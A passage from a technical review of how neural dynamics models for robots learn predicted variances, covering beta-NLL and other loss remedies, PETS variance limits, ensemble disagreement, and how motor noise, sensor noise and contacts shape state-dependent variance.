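On ObjectSlide, the difference came from a long tail of hard transitions. The likelihood-trained network had large errors and predicted large variances on these, while it fitted the easy transitions very accurately. Seitzer and colleagues found that the hard transitions were the ones with non-trivial physical interactions, which presumably means contact, since the task is to slide an object. A planner using this model would treat the result of a push as largely random, although it is predictable. Seitzer and colleagues also followed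 2,000 training transitions on Fetch-PickAndPlace and found that some had practically no influence on the mean.

### When weighting by the variance helps

Dividing the squared error by the variance is correct if the variance is real noise. Suppose two sensors read the same quantity with noise variances of 0.01 and 0.16. The plain average of the two readings has a variance of 0.043, which is higher than that of the better sensor alone. Weighting each reading by one over its variance reduces this to 0.0094. Sluijterman and colleagues point out that maximum likelihood has the same advantage, since with enough data and a correct model, no other consistent estimator has a lower variance. They caution that when the predicted mean is poor, the estimator favours regions where the mean is accurate instead of regions where the noise is low.

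Some results do favour likelihood training even when only the mean matters. *Halo* (2026) reports that heteroscedastic training gives better point forecasts of time series. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a particle-physics paper, training with the ordinary likelihood gave more accurate predictions on noise-free data than training with squared error.

In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2026) did not see the misfit problem. They trained networks on molecules, face photographs and tables of numbers, and stopped when the mean was most accurate on held-out data. The likelihood-trained means were about as accurate as means trained with a constant variance. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that other groups use the likelihood on validation data to decide when to stop training or which settings to choose, which can select a network whose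 mean has not finished learning.

Seitzer and colleagues selected their dynamics models by validation likelihood, so this might account for part of the gap on ObjectSlide and Fetch-PickAndPlace. It can't account for the result on the sine curve, where the network was trained for ten million updates. Network size may also matter, since Jordahn and colleagues assume networks large enough to fit every training point.

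### A mean that fits too well

Networks that large have the opposite problem, the overfitting mentioned in the previous section. The loss fits the variance to training errors, which are smaller than errors on new data. We can calculate the size of this gap for linear regression with constant noise, where the variance estimate $\hat\sigma^2$ is the average squared training error.

Fit $p$ coefficients to $n$ points with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The noise in the $n$ points has $n$ independent components. The fit can reproduce any pattern that $p$ coefficients can produce, so it absorbs $p$ of those components and leaves $n-p$ in the errors. Each component has an average square of $\sigma^2$, and therefore

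$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\sigma^2\big]=\frac{n-p}{n}\,\sigma^2 .$$

The example in the previous section has five transitions and one estimated mean, so $n=5$ and $p=1$, which gives a variance estimate of $0.8\sigma^2$. With 100 points and 50 coefficients, the estimate is half the true variance. The average squared error on new data at the same inputs is $(1+p/n)\sigma^2=1.5\sigma^2$, three times the estimate. An interval of one predicted standard deviation around the mean would therefore contain about 44% of new outcomes instead of 68%. When $p=n$, the estimate is zero.

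In linear regression, one can correct the variance estimate by dividing by $n-p$ instead of $n$, but a neural network has no equally simple count to subtract. When the network has enough capacity to pass through every training point, the error term disappears from the loss and only $\frac12\ln v$ is left. Its derivative with respect to $\ln v$ is a constant $\frac12$, so every step lowers the log-variance by a similar amount, and only a preset limit stops it. *Variational Variance* (Stirn and Knowles, 2021) adds that the variance acts like a learning rate for the mean. For training to settle, the steps should get smaller as the mean improves, but a shrinking variance makes them larger, so a tiny error can cause a very large update.

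*Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg, 2019) reports that the variance can be too small even when the mean is nearly perfect, using 500 points on a curve whose noise grows with the input. This evidence is weakened by a mistake that Stirn and Knowles found in the code. It left out the factor $\frac12$ in front of the log-variance, so the loss was smallest at half the correct variance. Correcting it clearly improved the variance learned by Detlefsen and colleagues' own method. When Seitzer and colleagues trained on the same kind of curve with the plain likelihood, the variance was well calibrated wherever there was data.

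The other evidence in Detlefsen and colleagues does not depend on that mistake. For each day of the year, they used the spread in maximum temperature across more than 130 years as the true variance. An ordinary mean-and-variance network severely underestimated this variance.

Jordahn and colleagues also saw predicted variances shrink to nearly zero across their experiments when they used no held-out data. The variances were often still larger where the errors on new data were larger. Multiplying them all by one factor, fitted on held-out data, restored a sensible scale.

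### How regularisation decides between the two failures

A network with too little freedom in its mean inflates the variance, and one with too much shrinks it. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, mapped what happens in between. They use separate networks for the mean, with weights $\theta$, and for the inverse of the variance, with weights $\phi$. They add a penalty on the size of each set of weights (regularisation), which pushes each output towards a smoother function:

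$$\rho\,\mathcal{L} + (1-\rho)\big[\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + (1-\gamma)\lVert\phi\rVert^2\big].$$

Here $\rho$ sets how much the likelihood loss $\mathcal{L}$ counts compared with the penalties, and $\gamma$ sets how much of the penalty falls on the mean. Both lie between 0 and 1, so every possible combination fits on a square. They found five regions on it:

| Region | Penalty | Mean | Predicted standard deviation |
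|---|---|---|---|
| U-I | Very strong on both | Constant | Constant |
| U-II | Strong on the mean | Constant, underfits | Absorbs the errors of the flat mean |
| O-I | Weak on the mean | Passes through the training points | Close to zero |
| O-II | Enough on the mean, very weak on the variance | Does not overfit | Matches each single training error |
| S | Moderate on both | Follows the data | Follows the typical error |

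The sine-curve failure looks like U-II in the part of the curve the model doesn't fit, and the collapse that Jordahn and colleagues describe is O-I. The boundary between U-II and O-I is sharp, so a small change in the penalty can take the predicted variance from nearly all misfit to close to zero.

Wong-Toi and colleagues tested whether this depends on the type of network by replacing the networks with arbitrary smooth functions and penalising their slopes. Solving this version numerically gave a similar map. They also proved that the smooth-function version has no solution without any penalty.

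The paper recommends searching only along the diagonal $\rho=1-\gamma$, which should always cross region S. This cuts the number of networks to train from $N^2$ to $N$. The results are mixed. On house-price data, the selected model had a mean squared error of 1.22 on standardised targets, where predicting a constant would give about 1. On a dataset of yacht designs, the competing method had an error of about 340 on the same scale, which suggests that it was badly tuned or unstable in this experiment. The paper reports no tests of the map on dynamics data.

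### Remedies with results on dynamics data

Seitzer and colleagues' own remedy is a reweighted loss, the *beta-NLL*:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta=\big\lfloor v^{\beta}\big\rfloor\left(\tfrac12\ln v+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2v}\right).$$

The brackets around $v^\beta$ mean that training treats the factor as a constant when it computes derivatives. The mean's derivative becomes $(\mu-y)/v^{1-\beta}$, so $\beta$ controls how strongly the variance affects the mean. The two transitions from the start of this section show the difference:

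| $\beta$ | Correction for an error of 0.01 | Correction for an error of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary likelihood) | 100 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (same as squared error) | 0.01 | 0.4 |

At $\beta=0.5$, both transitions contribute equally large gradients to the mean, much as they would under an absolute-error loss. The factor does not move the minimum for a network flexible enough to reach it, but changes which transitions a limited network fits well. On the sine curve, $\beta=0.5$ removed the problem across a wide range of network sizes and learning rates.

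The method adds almost no computation, but it has an extra setting to choose. Its loss also no longer measures how good the model is, so one has to monitor training with the ordinary likelihood.

Seitzer and colleagues compared it on both dynamics datasets with methods that treat the variance as uncertain. Detlefsen and colleagues put a probability distribution over the variance at each input and average over it, which gives a Student-t prediction with heavier tails than a Gaussian. Stirn and Knowles add a prior, which penalises distributions over the variance that are too far from plausible values. They tried several priors, and *VBEM* in the table below is a version with a fixed set of components. The table gives log-likelihoods on test data, where higher is better.

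| Training method | ObjectSlide error | ObjectSlide log-likelihood | Fetch error | Fetch log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian likelihood | 0.0192 | 7.97 | 0.00163 | 18.72 |
| Squared error | 0.0068 | – | 0.00103 | – |
| Beta-NLL, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.0064 | 9.28 | 0.00096 | 24.68 |
| Beta-NLL, $\beta=1$ | 0.0074 | 6.58 | 0.00102 | 21.32 |
| Student-t | 0.0155 | 11.30 | 0.00117 | 30.44 |
| VBEM | 0.0039 | 3.79 | 0.00104 | 17.39 |

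With $\beta=0.5$, the mean was about as accurate as with squared error, and the likelihood was better than with ordinary Gaussian maximum-likelihood training. The log-likelihood also varied much less between seeds. On Fetch-PickAndPlace its standard deviation was 0.08, compared with 7.32 for ordinary training. With $\beta=1$, the likelihood on ObjectSlide was worse than with ordinary training.

The Student-t had the best likelihoods in this table but a much worse mean on ObjectSlide. The derivative of its log-likelihood suggests why. For a Student-t with scale $s$ and $\nu$ degrees of freedom, the correction to the mean is proportional to $e/(\nu s^2+e^2)$, where $e$ is the error, so beyond a certain size, larger errors produce smaller corrections. This is useful when large errors are outliers, but on ObjectSlide many of them came from the physical interactions. VBEM had the most accurate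 mean on ObjectSlide and the worst likelihood, while a related method had the least accurate mean. The methods with a prior are also harder to implement, and one of them roughly doubles the training time.

Seitzer and colleagues also tried a loss that fits the mean by squared error and the standard deviation to the absolute error. It diverged on ObjectSlide and underestimated the variance elsewhere. An underestimate is expected because the average absolute value of Gaussian noise is 0.80 standard deviations.

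### Remedies tested on other data

Stirn and colleagues set a stricter standard for the mean: adding a variance output should not make it any worse than the same network trained on squared error alone. They call a model that meets the standard *faithful*, and two changes to the gradients are enough. They multiply the mean's gradient by the predicted variance, which cancels the division, and they block the variance's gradient from reaching the layers that both outputs share. At every training step, the weights behind the mean then change exactly as they would under squared error. (Beta-NLL with $\beta=1$ makes only the first of these changes.)

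On eleven small public datasets, the faithful mean was always the best or tied for best. On the naval data, its error was 0.025, compared with 0.533 for ordinary likelihood training. The variance results are less convincing. On the Boston house-price data, the faithful model's held-out log-likelihood was -17.4, compared with -2.04 for ordinary training and -0.97 for a variance fixed at 1. The paper's comparison still counts the faithful model as the best here because it leaves out models with a worse mean. A score that low most likely comes from predicted variances that are far too small, so the method protects the mean from overfitting but not the variance. The method also gives up the benefit of weighting by real noise, so its mean can never beat one trained with squared error.

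Stirn and colleagues also used the method to separate noise from misfit. They trained one model on clean images and another on the same images with added noise, then subtracted the first model's variance from the second's. The difference recovered the added noise. One could do the same in a robot simulator by switching the noise on and off. Data from a real robot has no clean version, although averages over repeated trials might come close.

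*Beyond Homoscedasticity* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the weighting, so that a larger predicted standard deviation increases a data point's weight in the mean's loss. The method is designed for data in which the rare cases matter most, such as photographs of very old people in age estimation. It might also help with contacts, which may be rare in robot data, but if their high variance is real noise, the network would concentrate on the transitions it can learn least from.

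A simpler approach is to hold the variance constant while training the mean, then train both. Nix and Weigend recommended this in 1994. Sluijterman and colleagues found that many later methods skip the first stage, and that including it fixes the sine-curve failure. It cut the error on the yacht data from 8.87 to 1.00 but made little difference on several other datasets. Freezing the mean afterwards or continuing to train it gave similar results.

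They also recommend penalising the variance network's weights about ten times as strongly as the mean's, because noise levels usually change more smoothly than the mean does. With this stronger penalty, their network learned the sine curve even when the mean was not trained first. If the mean is trained first, someone still has to decide when it is accurate enough to begin joint training. If its predictions at contacts are still wrong at that point, the variance there will rise and the same loop can start again.

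After this first phase, Detlefsen and colleagues keep alternating between updating the mean and updating the variance. They also draw each training batch from groups of neighbouring points, since an isolated point gives little information about the spread around it. The number of comparisons needed to find the neighbours grows with the square of the dataset size. For the 13 million Wheelbot transitions it would be about $1.7\times10^{14}$, so an approximate search would be necessary.

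To make training more stable, some researchers use the natural parametrisation, in which the network outputs $\mu/v$ and $-1/(2v)$ instead of the mean $\mu$ and the variance $v$. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, this parametrisation gave the least accurate mean of the three losses compared on noise-free data, and data from a deterministic simulator are also noise-free.

Jordahn and colleagues train a network in the usual way, freeze it, and then fit the variance on held-out data. They use the Gaussian likelihood to fit one linear function per layer, which predicts the variance from that layer's activations. The final prediction is an average of Gaussians, one per layer, all with the same mean. The variance doesn't collapse because the held-out errors are not artificially small, and the feedback loop can't start because the mean no longer changes.

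They use all the layers because the last one may have lost information needed to predict the variance. Training a network only on the mean doesn't encourage it to keep an input that affects the noise but not the average outcome. For a robot, such an input could indicate loose gravel, which makes the motion less repeatable without changing it on average. The faithful method has the same weakness, because its variance output depends on features trained only to predict the mean.

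On most datasets, freezing the mean and fitting the variance on held-out data matched or beat training the two together, even after the competing methods were rescaled on the same held-out data. For one molecular property, 200 held-out points were enough. Beta-NLL did better on California house prices. The method also keeps any errors in the frozen mean. On one molecular property, the mean's error was 0.077, against 0.044 for a network trained with the ordinary likelihood. The variance is fitted to the size of the error on new data, so a mean that misses every contact would still produce a high variance at contacts. None of the papers that propose this method, the faithful method or training the mean first tests its method on dynamics data.

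## Predictions away from the training data: variance limits and ensembles

A planner often queries a dynamics model at states and actions unlike any in the training data. The likelihood loss is a sum over recorded transitions, so two networks that give the same outputs at every recorded input have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. The predicted variance at a new input therefore depends on how the fitted network happens to generalize.

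The exponential that keeps the variance positive makes this worse. Suppose the recorded pitch rates lie between 0 and 1, and the log-variance rises linearly from -6 to -4 over that range, so the variance rises from 0.0025 to 0.018. Many networks continue in roughly straight lines outside their data. Continuing this line gives a log-variance of 4 and a variance of 55 at a pitch rate of 5, and a log-variance of -16 and a variance of about 0.0000001 at -5.

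Chua and colleagues found that the variance predicted by PETS at unseen states occasionally collapsed to zero or grew towards infinity. Unseen states are common in their method, which repeatedly controls the robot using the latest model and adds the results to the training data. If the variance collapses, the planner treats an unreliable prediction as certain, and if it grows too large, the simulated states scatter so widely that their average reward is useless for comparing actions. A Gaussian process avoids both problems because its variance has an upper limit and changes smoothly.

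### The two limits in PETS

Chua and colleagues fixed this with three lines of code and a penalty. Let $\ell$ be the raw network output, and let $M$ and $m$ be upper and lower limits on the log-variance. The code uses $\mathrm{softplus}(x)=\ln(1+e^x)$, which is close to $x$ when $x$ is large and close to 0 when $x$ is very negative.

1. $\ell_1 = M-\mathrm{softplus}(M-\ell)$ applies the upper limit. If $\ell$ is far below $M$, the line returns almost exactly $\ell$. If $\ell$ is far above $M$, the softplus term vanishes and the line returns $M$.
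2. $\ell_2 = m+\mathrm{softplus}(\ell_1-m)$ applies the lower limit in the same way.
3. $v=e^{\ell_2}$ turns the result into a variance.

Some algebra gives a simpler form. With $u=e^{\ell}$ as the raw variance, the three lines amount to

$$v = e^{m} + \frac{1}{1/u+1/e^{M}}.$$

The lower limit is therefore a constant that the code adds to every variance. With limits of 0.0001 and 1, the formula gives:

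| Raw variance $u$ | Predicted variance $v$ |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.04 | 0.0386 |
| 1 | 0.5001 |
| 1,000 | 0.9991 |

A hard cut-off would also keep the variance in range, but its slope is zero outside the limits, so training could not correct an output that had gone past them. The softplus avoids this problem because its slope is never zero.

The limits $M$ and $m$ are also learned, and the likelihood alone would not keep them from ending up far outside the range needed to fit the data. Chua and colleagues therefore add a small penalty, which we can write as $\lambda(M-m)$, that pulls the limits together. The likelihood term counteracts this pull when a limit starts to distort the variance on real transitions.

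A short calculation shows where the lower limit settles. Suppose it holds up the variance of a fraction $p$ of the transitions, whose average squared error is $\overline{e^2}$. If the loss is an average over transitions, the pull of the penalty balances the likelihood when

$$p\left(1-\frac{\overline{e^2}}{e^m}\right)=\lambda .$$

Since the bracket is less than 1, $p$ must be larger than $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.01$, the limit rises until it increases the variance of more than 1% of transitions.

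Chua and colleagues report that the limits helped significantly, but the limits only keep the variance within its range on the training data. Far from that data, the model may still predict a variance as low as that of the least noisy state it was trained on.

### A lower limit in a system without noise

Because the code adds $e^m$ to every variance, a model of a deterministic system predicts some noise even if its mean is exact. *Mind the Uncertainty* uses the same formula but fixes the limits by hand. The log-variance limits are -10 and 4 in its maze task, and the lower limit is -6 for a simulated running robot. The targets are not normalised, so these lower limits are standard deviations of 0.0067 and 0.05 in the state's own units. For a joint angle, 0.05 radians is almost three degrees per step. The simulator adds noise to the runner only above a forward speed of 6, but the planner simulates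 at least 0.05 of noise at every speed.

If the limits are learned, the lower one follows the network's smallest errors on the training data. In a deterministic system those errors come entirely from imperfect fit, so the lower limit mostly reflects how well the network fits its easiest transitions.

A lower limit also helps during training, because it caps the factor by which a small variance multiplies the corrections to the mean. This cap is about 400 for a log-variance limit of -6 and about 22,000 for a limit of -10.

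Many later systems copied the design. Singh inspected 13 public repositories and found it in 10, though in two of those the limits stay fixed unless the user turns on training for them. Singh found the repositories through search engines and calls them a convenience sample, so the true share could be quite different. The released code for Li and colleagues' robot model varies the design by setting the upper limit to the lower limit plus a learned gap, so the lower limit cancels out of the penalty.

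Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, also train the variance limits, on simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks whose dynamics they assume to be deterministic. They judge safety by the differences between the means that five networks predict, not by the predicted variance.

### How an ensemble combines its members

Differences between the networks' predictions are meant to show when an input is unfamiliar, which the variance limits cannot do. In PETS, each of the five networks starts from its own random weights and trains on its own resampled dataset. Chua and colleagues build each dataset by drawing $N$ transitions at random, with replacement, from the $N$ they have recorded, so some appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. Luo and Ma skip the resampling, so their networks differ only in their initial weights and the random batches they train on.

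Near the data, the networks in an ensemble fit much the same points and so make similar predictions. Elsewhere, the loss does nothing to make their predictions match. Chua and colleagues illustrate this with two networks trained on 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve, with a wide gap in the middle. The two networks' predictions are similar near the points and tend to differ far from them.

The ensemble's prediction is a *mixture*: pick one of the $B$ members at random, then draw the next state from its Gaussian. For one state variable,

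$$p(y)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathcal N(y;\,\mu_b,\,v_b).$$

The mean of the mixture, $\bar\mu$, is the average of the members' means. For its variance, note that the average of $y^2$ under member $b$ is $v_b+\mu_b^2$. Averaging this over the members and subtracting $\bar\mu^2$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\underbrace{\frac1B\sum_b v_b}_{\text{mean of the variances}}+\underbrace{\frac1B\sum_b(\mu_b-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{variance of the means}}.$$

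Suppose five ensemble members predict means of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, each with a variance of 0.04. The average mean is 1.0, and the squared deviations from it average 0.004. The total variance is $0.04+0.004=0.044$, of which disagreement between the members accounts for 9%. If the means at an unfamiliar input were instead 0.2, 1.9, 1.0, -0.5 and 2.4, with the same predicted variances, their average would still be 1.0, but disagreement would add 1.13 and account for 97% of the total.

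The same formula holds for covariance matrices when there are several state variables. The disagreement term can then contain correlations between them even if every ensemble member predicts a diagonal covariance.

Five ensemble members give only a rough estimate of disagreement. If their means were independent draws from a Gaussian, the usual variance estimate (which divides by four instead of five) would be at most a quarter of the true variance about 9% of the time.

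### Reading the two terms as aleatoric and epistemic

Like Chua and colleagues, Frauenknecht and colleagues interpret the first term as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. Separating the two is useful because they call for opposite responses. The maze in *Mind the Uncertainty* has a bridge where strong sideways winds blow at random. An agent that explores wherever total variance is high would keep returning to the bridge, although more data cannot make the wind predictable. The method therefore rewards the planner for ensemble disagreement and penalises it for predicted variance.

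Its measure of disagreement adds the variance of the members' predicted variances to the variance of their predicted means. These terms have different units, so measuring the state in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the first by $10^8$ and the second by $10^4$.

To see when the reading holds, split each member's mean into the true average $f$, an error $\beta$ that all members share, and an error $\delta_b$ of its own: $\mu_b=f+\beta+\delta_b$. If each predicted variance has reached its best value, it equals the noise variance $\sigma^2$ plus the squared error of that member's mean. Let the members' own errors average to zero and have variance $\tau^2$. Then

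$$\text{mean of the variances}=\sigma^2+\beta^2+\tau^2,\qquad \text{variance of the means}=\tau^2.$$

The mean of the ensemble members' predicted variances matches the system's noise only if the shared error is zero and the members' own errors are small compared with the noise. The variance of their predicted means measures the members' own errors but not the shared error.

The five members above could be models of a deterministic robot whose true next value is 1.2. Their errors would be 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, so the variances that maximize likelihood would be the squared errors, 0.04, 0.01, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.04, which average 0.044. Under the common interpretation, this robot would have a noise variance of 0.044 and an epistemic variance of 0.004. But the robot has no noise, and the squared error of the ensemble's mean is 0.04.

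According to Frauenknecht and colleagues, disagreement between ensemble members indicates where the model differs from the real system if the network has enough capacity. They also assume that the members are unbiased wherever disagreement is low. Under those conditions, disagreement in their example is low near the training data and high away from it, much like the model's actual error. Luo and Ma found that disagreement behaved as epistemic uncertainty should. It was low at first only near the states their initial policy visited, and it fell over a wider region as the agent collected more varied data.

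Both results concern the disagreement. The mean of the variances is harder to defend far from the data, because each member's variance there is arbitrary within its limits. Suppose four members output 0.04 and the fifth outputs its upper limit of 1. The average is 0.23, almost six times what the other four predict. When Frauenknecht and colleagues remove disagreement from the prediction, they combine the variances by averaging their inverses, which gives about 0.05 here. But this method is sensitive to variances that are too small. If the fifth member had output 0.0001 instead, the combined variance would be 0.0005. They use the combined variance only where disagreement is low, which should make both cases rarer.

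### Errors that every member makes

Training ensemble members separately does little to reduce an error they all share. Five linear models of the Wheelbot, each trained on its own resampled dataset, would all miss the steering, which appears only in the nonlinear equations. Five networks without the floor surface as an input would all learn roughly the same average over surfaces. If likelihood training makes one member fit contacts poorly, it may do the same to every member. In each case the members can agree closely on a wrong prediction, and the variances they learn from the resulting errors look like noise.

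Resampling does not help much here either, because the resampled datasets all come from the same recording and share its sensor errors and gaps.

Singh's measurements on the four-legged robot ANYmal D are consistent with this. At one step ahead, the mean squared error of five separately trained models was 2.6 times what their disagreement implied. Some of that gap may come from noise, which disagreement isn't meant to measure, and some from model inadequacy, which disagreement can't reveal.

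### What shared layers do to disagreement

To save computation, some ensembles share most of their layers between members. In the released robot model of Li and colleagues, one recurrent network (a network that keeps a memory of earlier inputs) processes the history and passes the result to five small output networks. Singh counted 636,672 state-prediction parameters in the shared part and 77,492 in each output network, so each member has 89% of its parameters in common with every other member. The offline training code does not resample the data for each member, but the online code does.

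Sharing layers limits where the ensemble members' predictions can differ. If the shared layers map two situations to the same internal features, each of the five output networks must make the same prediction for both. An unfamiliar state whose features resemble those of familiar states will get five similar predictions.

Singh measured the effect by training five complete models separately and comparing them with ensembles that share layers, on recordings of the walking robot that neither had trained on:

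| Steps ahead | Disagreement larger by a factor of | Error smaller by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 1.81 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 1.65 | 1.23 |
| 368 | 1.49 | 1.70 |

At every horizon, separate models disagreed more than models that shared layers. At 100 steps, separating them lowered the ratio of average error to average disagreement from 10.5 to 5.2, but a calibrated Gaussian would give 0.80. Sharing layers therefore explains part of the shortfall in disagreement and leaves a large part unexplained.

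The comparison probably overstates the effect of sharing, because the separate models also had 3.5 times as many parameters and saw the data in different orders. With equal numbers of parameters, the gain was 1.8, too small for the test to detect with only four independent trajectories. Replacing the sampled squared-error loss with the Gaussian likelihood did not detectably change the disagreement, which makes sense because disagreement comes from the means.

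### Agreement when the floor changes

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, studied an ensemble whose members share even more. The model predicts the next camera image in a simulated task where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. A large network, trained beforehand on unlabelled images and then *frozen* so that its weights no longer change, converts each image into features. A smaller predictor learns how actions change those features. Khan and Šiljak trained three such predictors, each on its own random subset of 4,000 recorded episodes. The predictors output no variance, so their disagreement was the only uncertainty estimate available.

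In familiar conditions it was useful. One step ahead, its rank correlation with the error in the block's position was 0.56. They then changed the simulated world partway through 200 test runs and compared each run with an identical one without the change:

| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 times as large | 0.77 times as large |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.07 |
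| Sudden shove, at the step it happens | 11.2 | 1.00 |

The last figure is expected, since the predictors could not have predicted the shove. But two steps later, when the input images showed the displaced block, disagreement was 0.74 times its normal level. The largest rise, to 1.13 times normal, came from a change in lighting that did not affect the physics. Used as an alarm with a 5% false-positive rate, disagreement flagged only 2% of the runs with the slippery floor.

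The frozen features are not the main reason, because they contained information that the predictors ignored. A small classifier using the same features could tell the slippery floor from the normal one with a score of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. When Khan and Šiljak removed all motion from the input by replacing the two earlier images with copies of the current one, the prediction error changed by at most a few percent, even on the slippery floor. Swapping in images from a different run raised the error by 6% to 65%.

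Khan and Šiljak trace this to the training data, which have a single friction value. On the normal floor the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current image and the action nearly determine the next image. The predictors could therefore fit the data without learning how the block's motion reveals friction, and more varied initial weights would not have changed that. Training on several levels of friction would probably fix this case, but the next change might be in the block's weight or another property that is constant in the training data.

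The evidence comes from one deterministic simulation with three ensemble members, trained for about 5% as many steps as the original released model. More training would change the absolute level of disagreement and how often the alarm goes off. The finding that motion is ignored is better supported, since the fully trained original model ignored it too.

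## What state- and action-dependent variance captures

A probabilistic network usually predicts different variances for different states and actions. The differences can come from noise in the motors or sensors, contacts that can end in different ways, hidden variables or a poor fit. Hidden variables and a poor fit can produce such differences even in a system with no randomness, so the differences alone are weak evidence about where a robot's behavior is random.

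### Noise in the motors

Suppose a controller commands an action $a$ but the motors deliver $a+\eta$, where $\eta$ is random with mean zero and covariance $S$. The next state is then $f(s,a+\eta)$. If the noise is small, a straight-line approximation around the commanded action is accurate enough:

$$s_{t+1}\approx f(s,a)+B(s,a)\,\eta,\qquad B=\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}.$$

The matrix $B$ has a row for each state variable and a column for each action, and each entry is the change in that state variable per unit of that action. Averaging the product of $B\eta$ with its own transpose gives the covariance of the next state:

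$$\mathrm{Cov}(s_{t+1})\approx B\,S\,B^\top .$$

Even if $S$ never changes, this covariance does, because the effect of an action depends on what the robot is doing.

A car shows how. *Terminal Matters* describes a simulated car by its position and heading, and steers it with a speed $u$ and a steering angle $\phi$. In a short time step $\tau$ the car moves a distance $\tau u$ along its heading and turns by $(\tau u/L)\tan\phi$, where $L$ is the distance between the axles. Take $\tau=0.1$ s and $L=2.5$ m, and suppose the speed has a noise of 0.1 m/s and the steering angle a noise of 0.02 radians (both standard deviations). With the wheels pointing straight ahead, the formula gives:

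| Direction and speed | Std. dev. east | Std. dev. north | Std. dev. of heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, 2 m/s | 1 cm | 0 | 0.0016 rad |
| North, 2 m/s | 0 | 1 cm | 0.0016 rad |
| North-east, 2 m/s | 0.7 cm | 0.7 cm | 0.0016 rad |
| East, 10 m/s | 1 cm | 0 | 0.0080 rad |

The motors are equally noisy in every row. On the north-east course the two position errors are always equal, so their correlation is 1, which a diagonal covariance cannot represent.

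The formula also limits how many directions the noise can take. The simulated running robot that Chua and colleagues use has 17 state variables and 6 motors, so motor noise can spread the next state in at most 6 independent directions, leaving almost no variance in the other 11. The full-covariance negative log-likelihood has no lower bound when some direction has zero variance, so using it would be a problem here even though the noise is real.

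Motor limits also make the variance depend on the action. If a controller asks for a motor's maximum torque, noise can only lower the torque, and half the time the motor delivers exactly the maximum. The standard deviation of the delivered torque is then 58% of its usual value, and the average torque falls below the maximum by 0.4 of the usual standard deviation. A network trained on such data should learn a lower variance at full torque than at half torque.

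As with the Wheelbot's torque ripple, the choice of input matters: a network that received the torque actually delivered could predict the same transitions.

For the parking car, *Terminal Matters* uses a variance formula with one term that grows with the distance driven and another for turning. It fits the coefficients to the scatter of transitions in simulation rather than deriving the variance from motor noise. Under this formula, doubling the speed doubles the variance of the heading, whereas a steering error of constant size would quadruple it. The paper attributes the scatter to motor error and to the mismatch between the simple steering equations and the simulator's physics. So a variance that depends on the controls much as motor noise would can still include model error.

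### Noise in the sensors

As we saw, a network learns a variance of about $2r$ for a robot standing still, where $r$ is the variance of a single sensor reading. The amount changes once the robot moves. Take a deterministic system with one state variable, and let $F$ be the slope of the next state with respect to the current one, so that an error of 1 in the current state becomes an error of $F$ in the next. If the states in the dataset have variance $p$ and everything is Gaussian, then after one reading the true state is still uncertain by $pr/(p+r)$. The dynamics multiply this by $F^2$, and the noise in the target reading adds another $r$:

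$$v = r + F^2\,\frac{p\,r}{p+r}.$$

With widely spread states and $F=1$, this variance is $2r$, the same as for the robot standing still. It is higher where the dynamics push nearby states apart, for example $3.25r$ when $F=1.5$. A sensor with the same noise everywhere therefore gives a variance that depends on the state.

The best variance also depends on which controller collected the data. Suppose an early controller lets a balancing robot sway widely, and a better one keeps its angle within a range about as narrow as the sensor noise, so that $p=r$. At $F=1$ the best variance drops from $2r$ to $1.5r$, although neither the robot nor the sensor has changed.

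Sensor noise also affects planning differently from motor noise because it does not move the robot. A planner that samples next states from the predicted Gaussian therefore simulates disturbances at every step that the real robot never feels. Averaging several past readings would reduce the variance that comes from noisy inputs, but not the variance caused by gusts of wind.

### Contacts and jumps

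Contact can split one action into different outcomes. Among the objects that the robot pushes in *Terminal Matters* is a toy truck, which can roll when the push comes from certain directions. Suppose a particular push slides it 2 cm or sends it rolling 10 cm, with little variation around either distance. If the truck rolls with probability $q$, the variance of the distance is

$$q(1-q)\,(10-2)^2 .$$

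For $q=0.5$ the best Gaussian has a mean of 6 cm and a standard deviation of 4 cm. For $q=0.1$ the mean is 2.8 cm and the standard deviation is 2.4 cm. Both Gaussians have the correct mean and variance, but only about half of the pushes end within one standard deviation of the mean for $q=0.5$, and 90% do for $q=0.1$. The other 10% are the rolling trucks, which end up three standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian puts only about one outcome in 740 at least that far above its mean.

 

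Such a split isn't necessarily random. The truck might roll or slide depending on a millimetre's difference in where the robot touches it. Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas (2021), in *Model-Based Micro-Data Reinforcement Learning*, show the same effect in a system that has no noise. They use Acrobot, a simulated pendulum with two links that a motor at the joint has to swing upright. They record each link's angle as a number between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, with 0 for a link hanging straight down. When a link passes through the upright position, its recorded angle therefore jumps between 3.14 and -3.14, although the link has barely moved.

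If a model predicts that the link is equally likely to be on either side of the top at the next step, the best single Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.14 radians. That mean is the angle of a link hanging down, opposite the link's actual position. A more accurate model is uncertain over a narrower band of angles around the top, but the standard deviation inside that band is just as large.

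Kégl and colleagues compared a network that outputs one Gaussian with one that outputs a mixture of ten. On test data from a simple controller, the single Gaussian's mean explained 57% of the variance one step ahead, and the mixture's mean explained 96%. When they replaced the angles in the target with their sines and cosines, which do not jump, both explained 99.9%. The physics was the same in both versions, so much of the large variance came from how they represented the angle.

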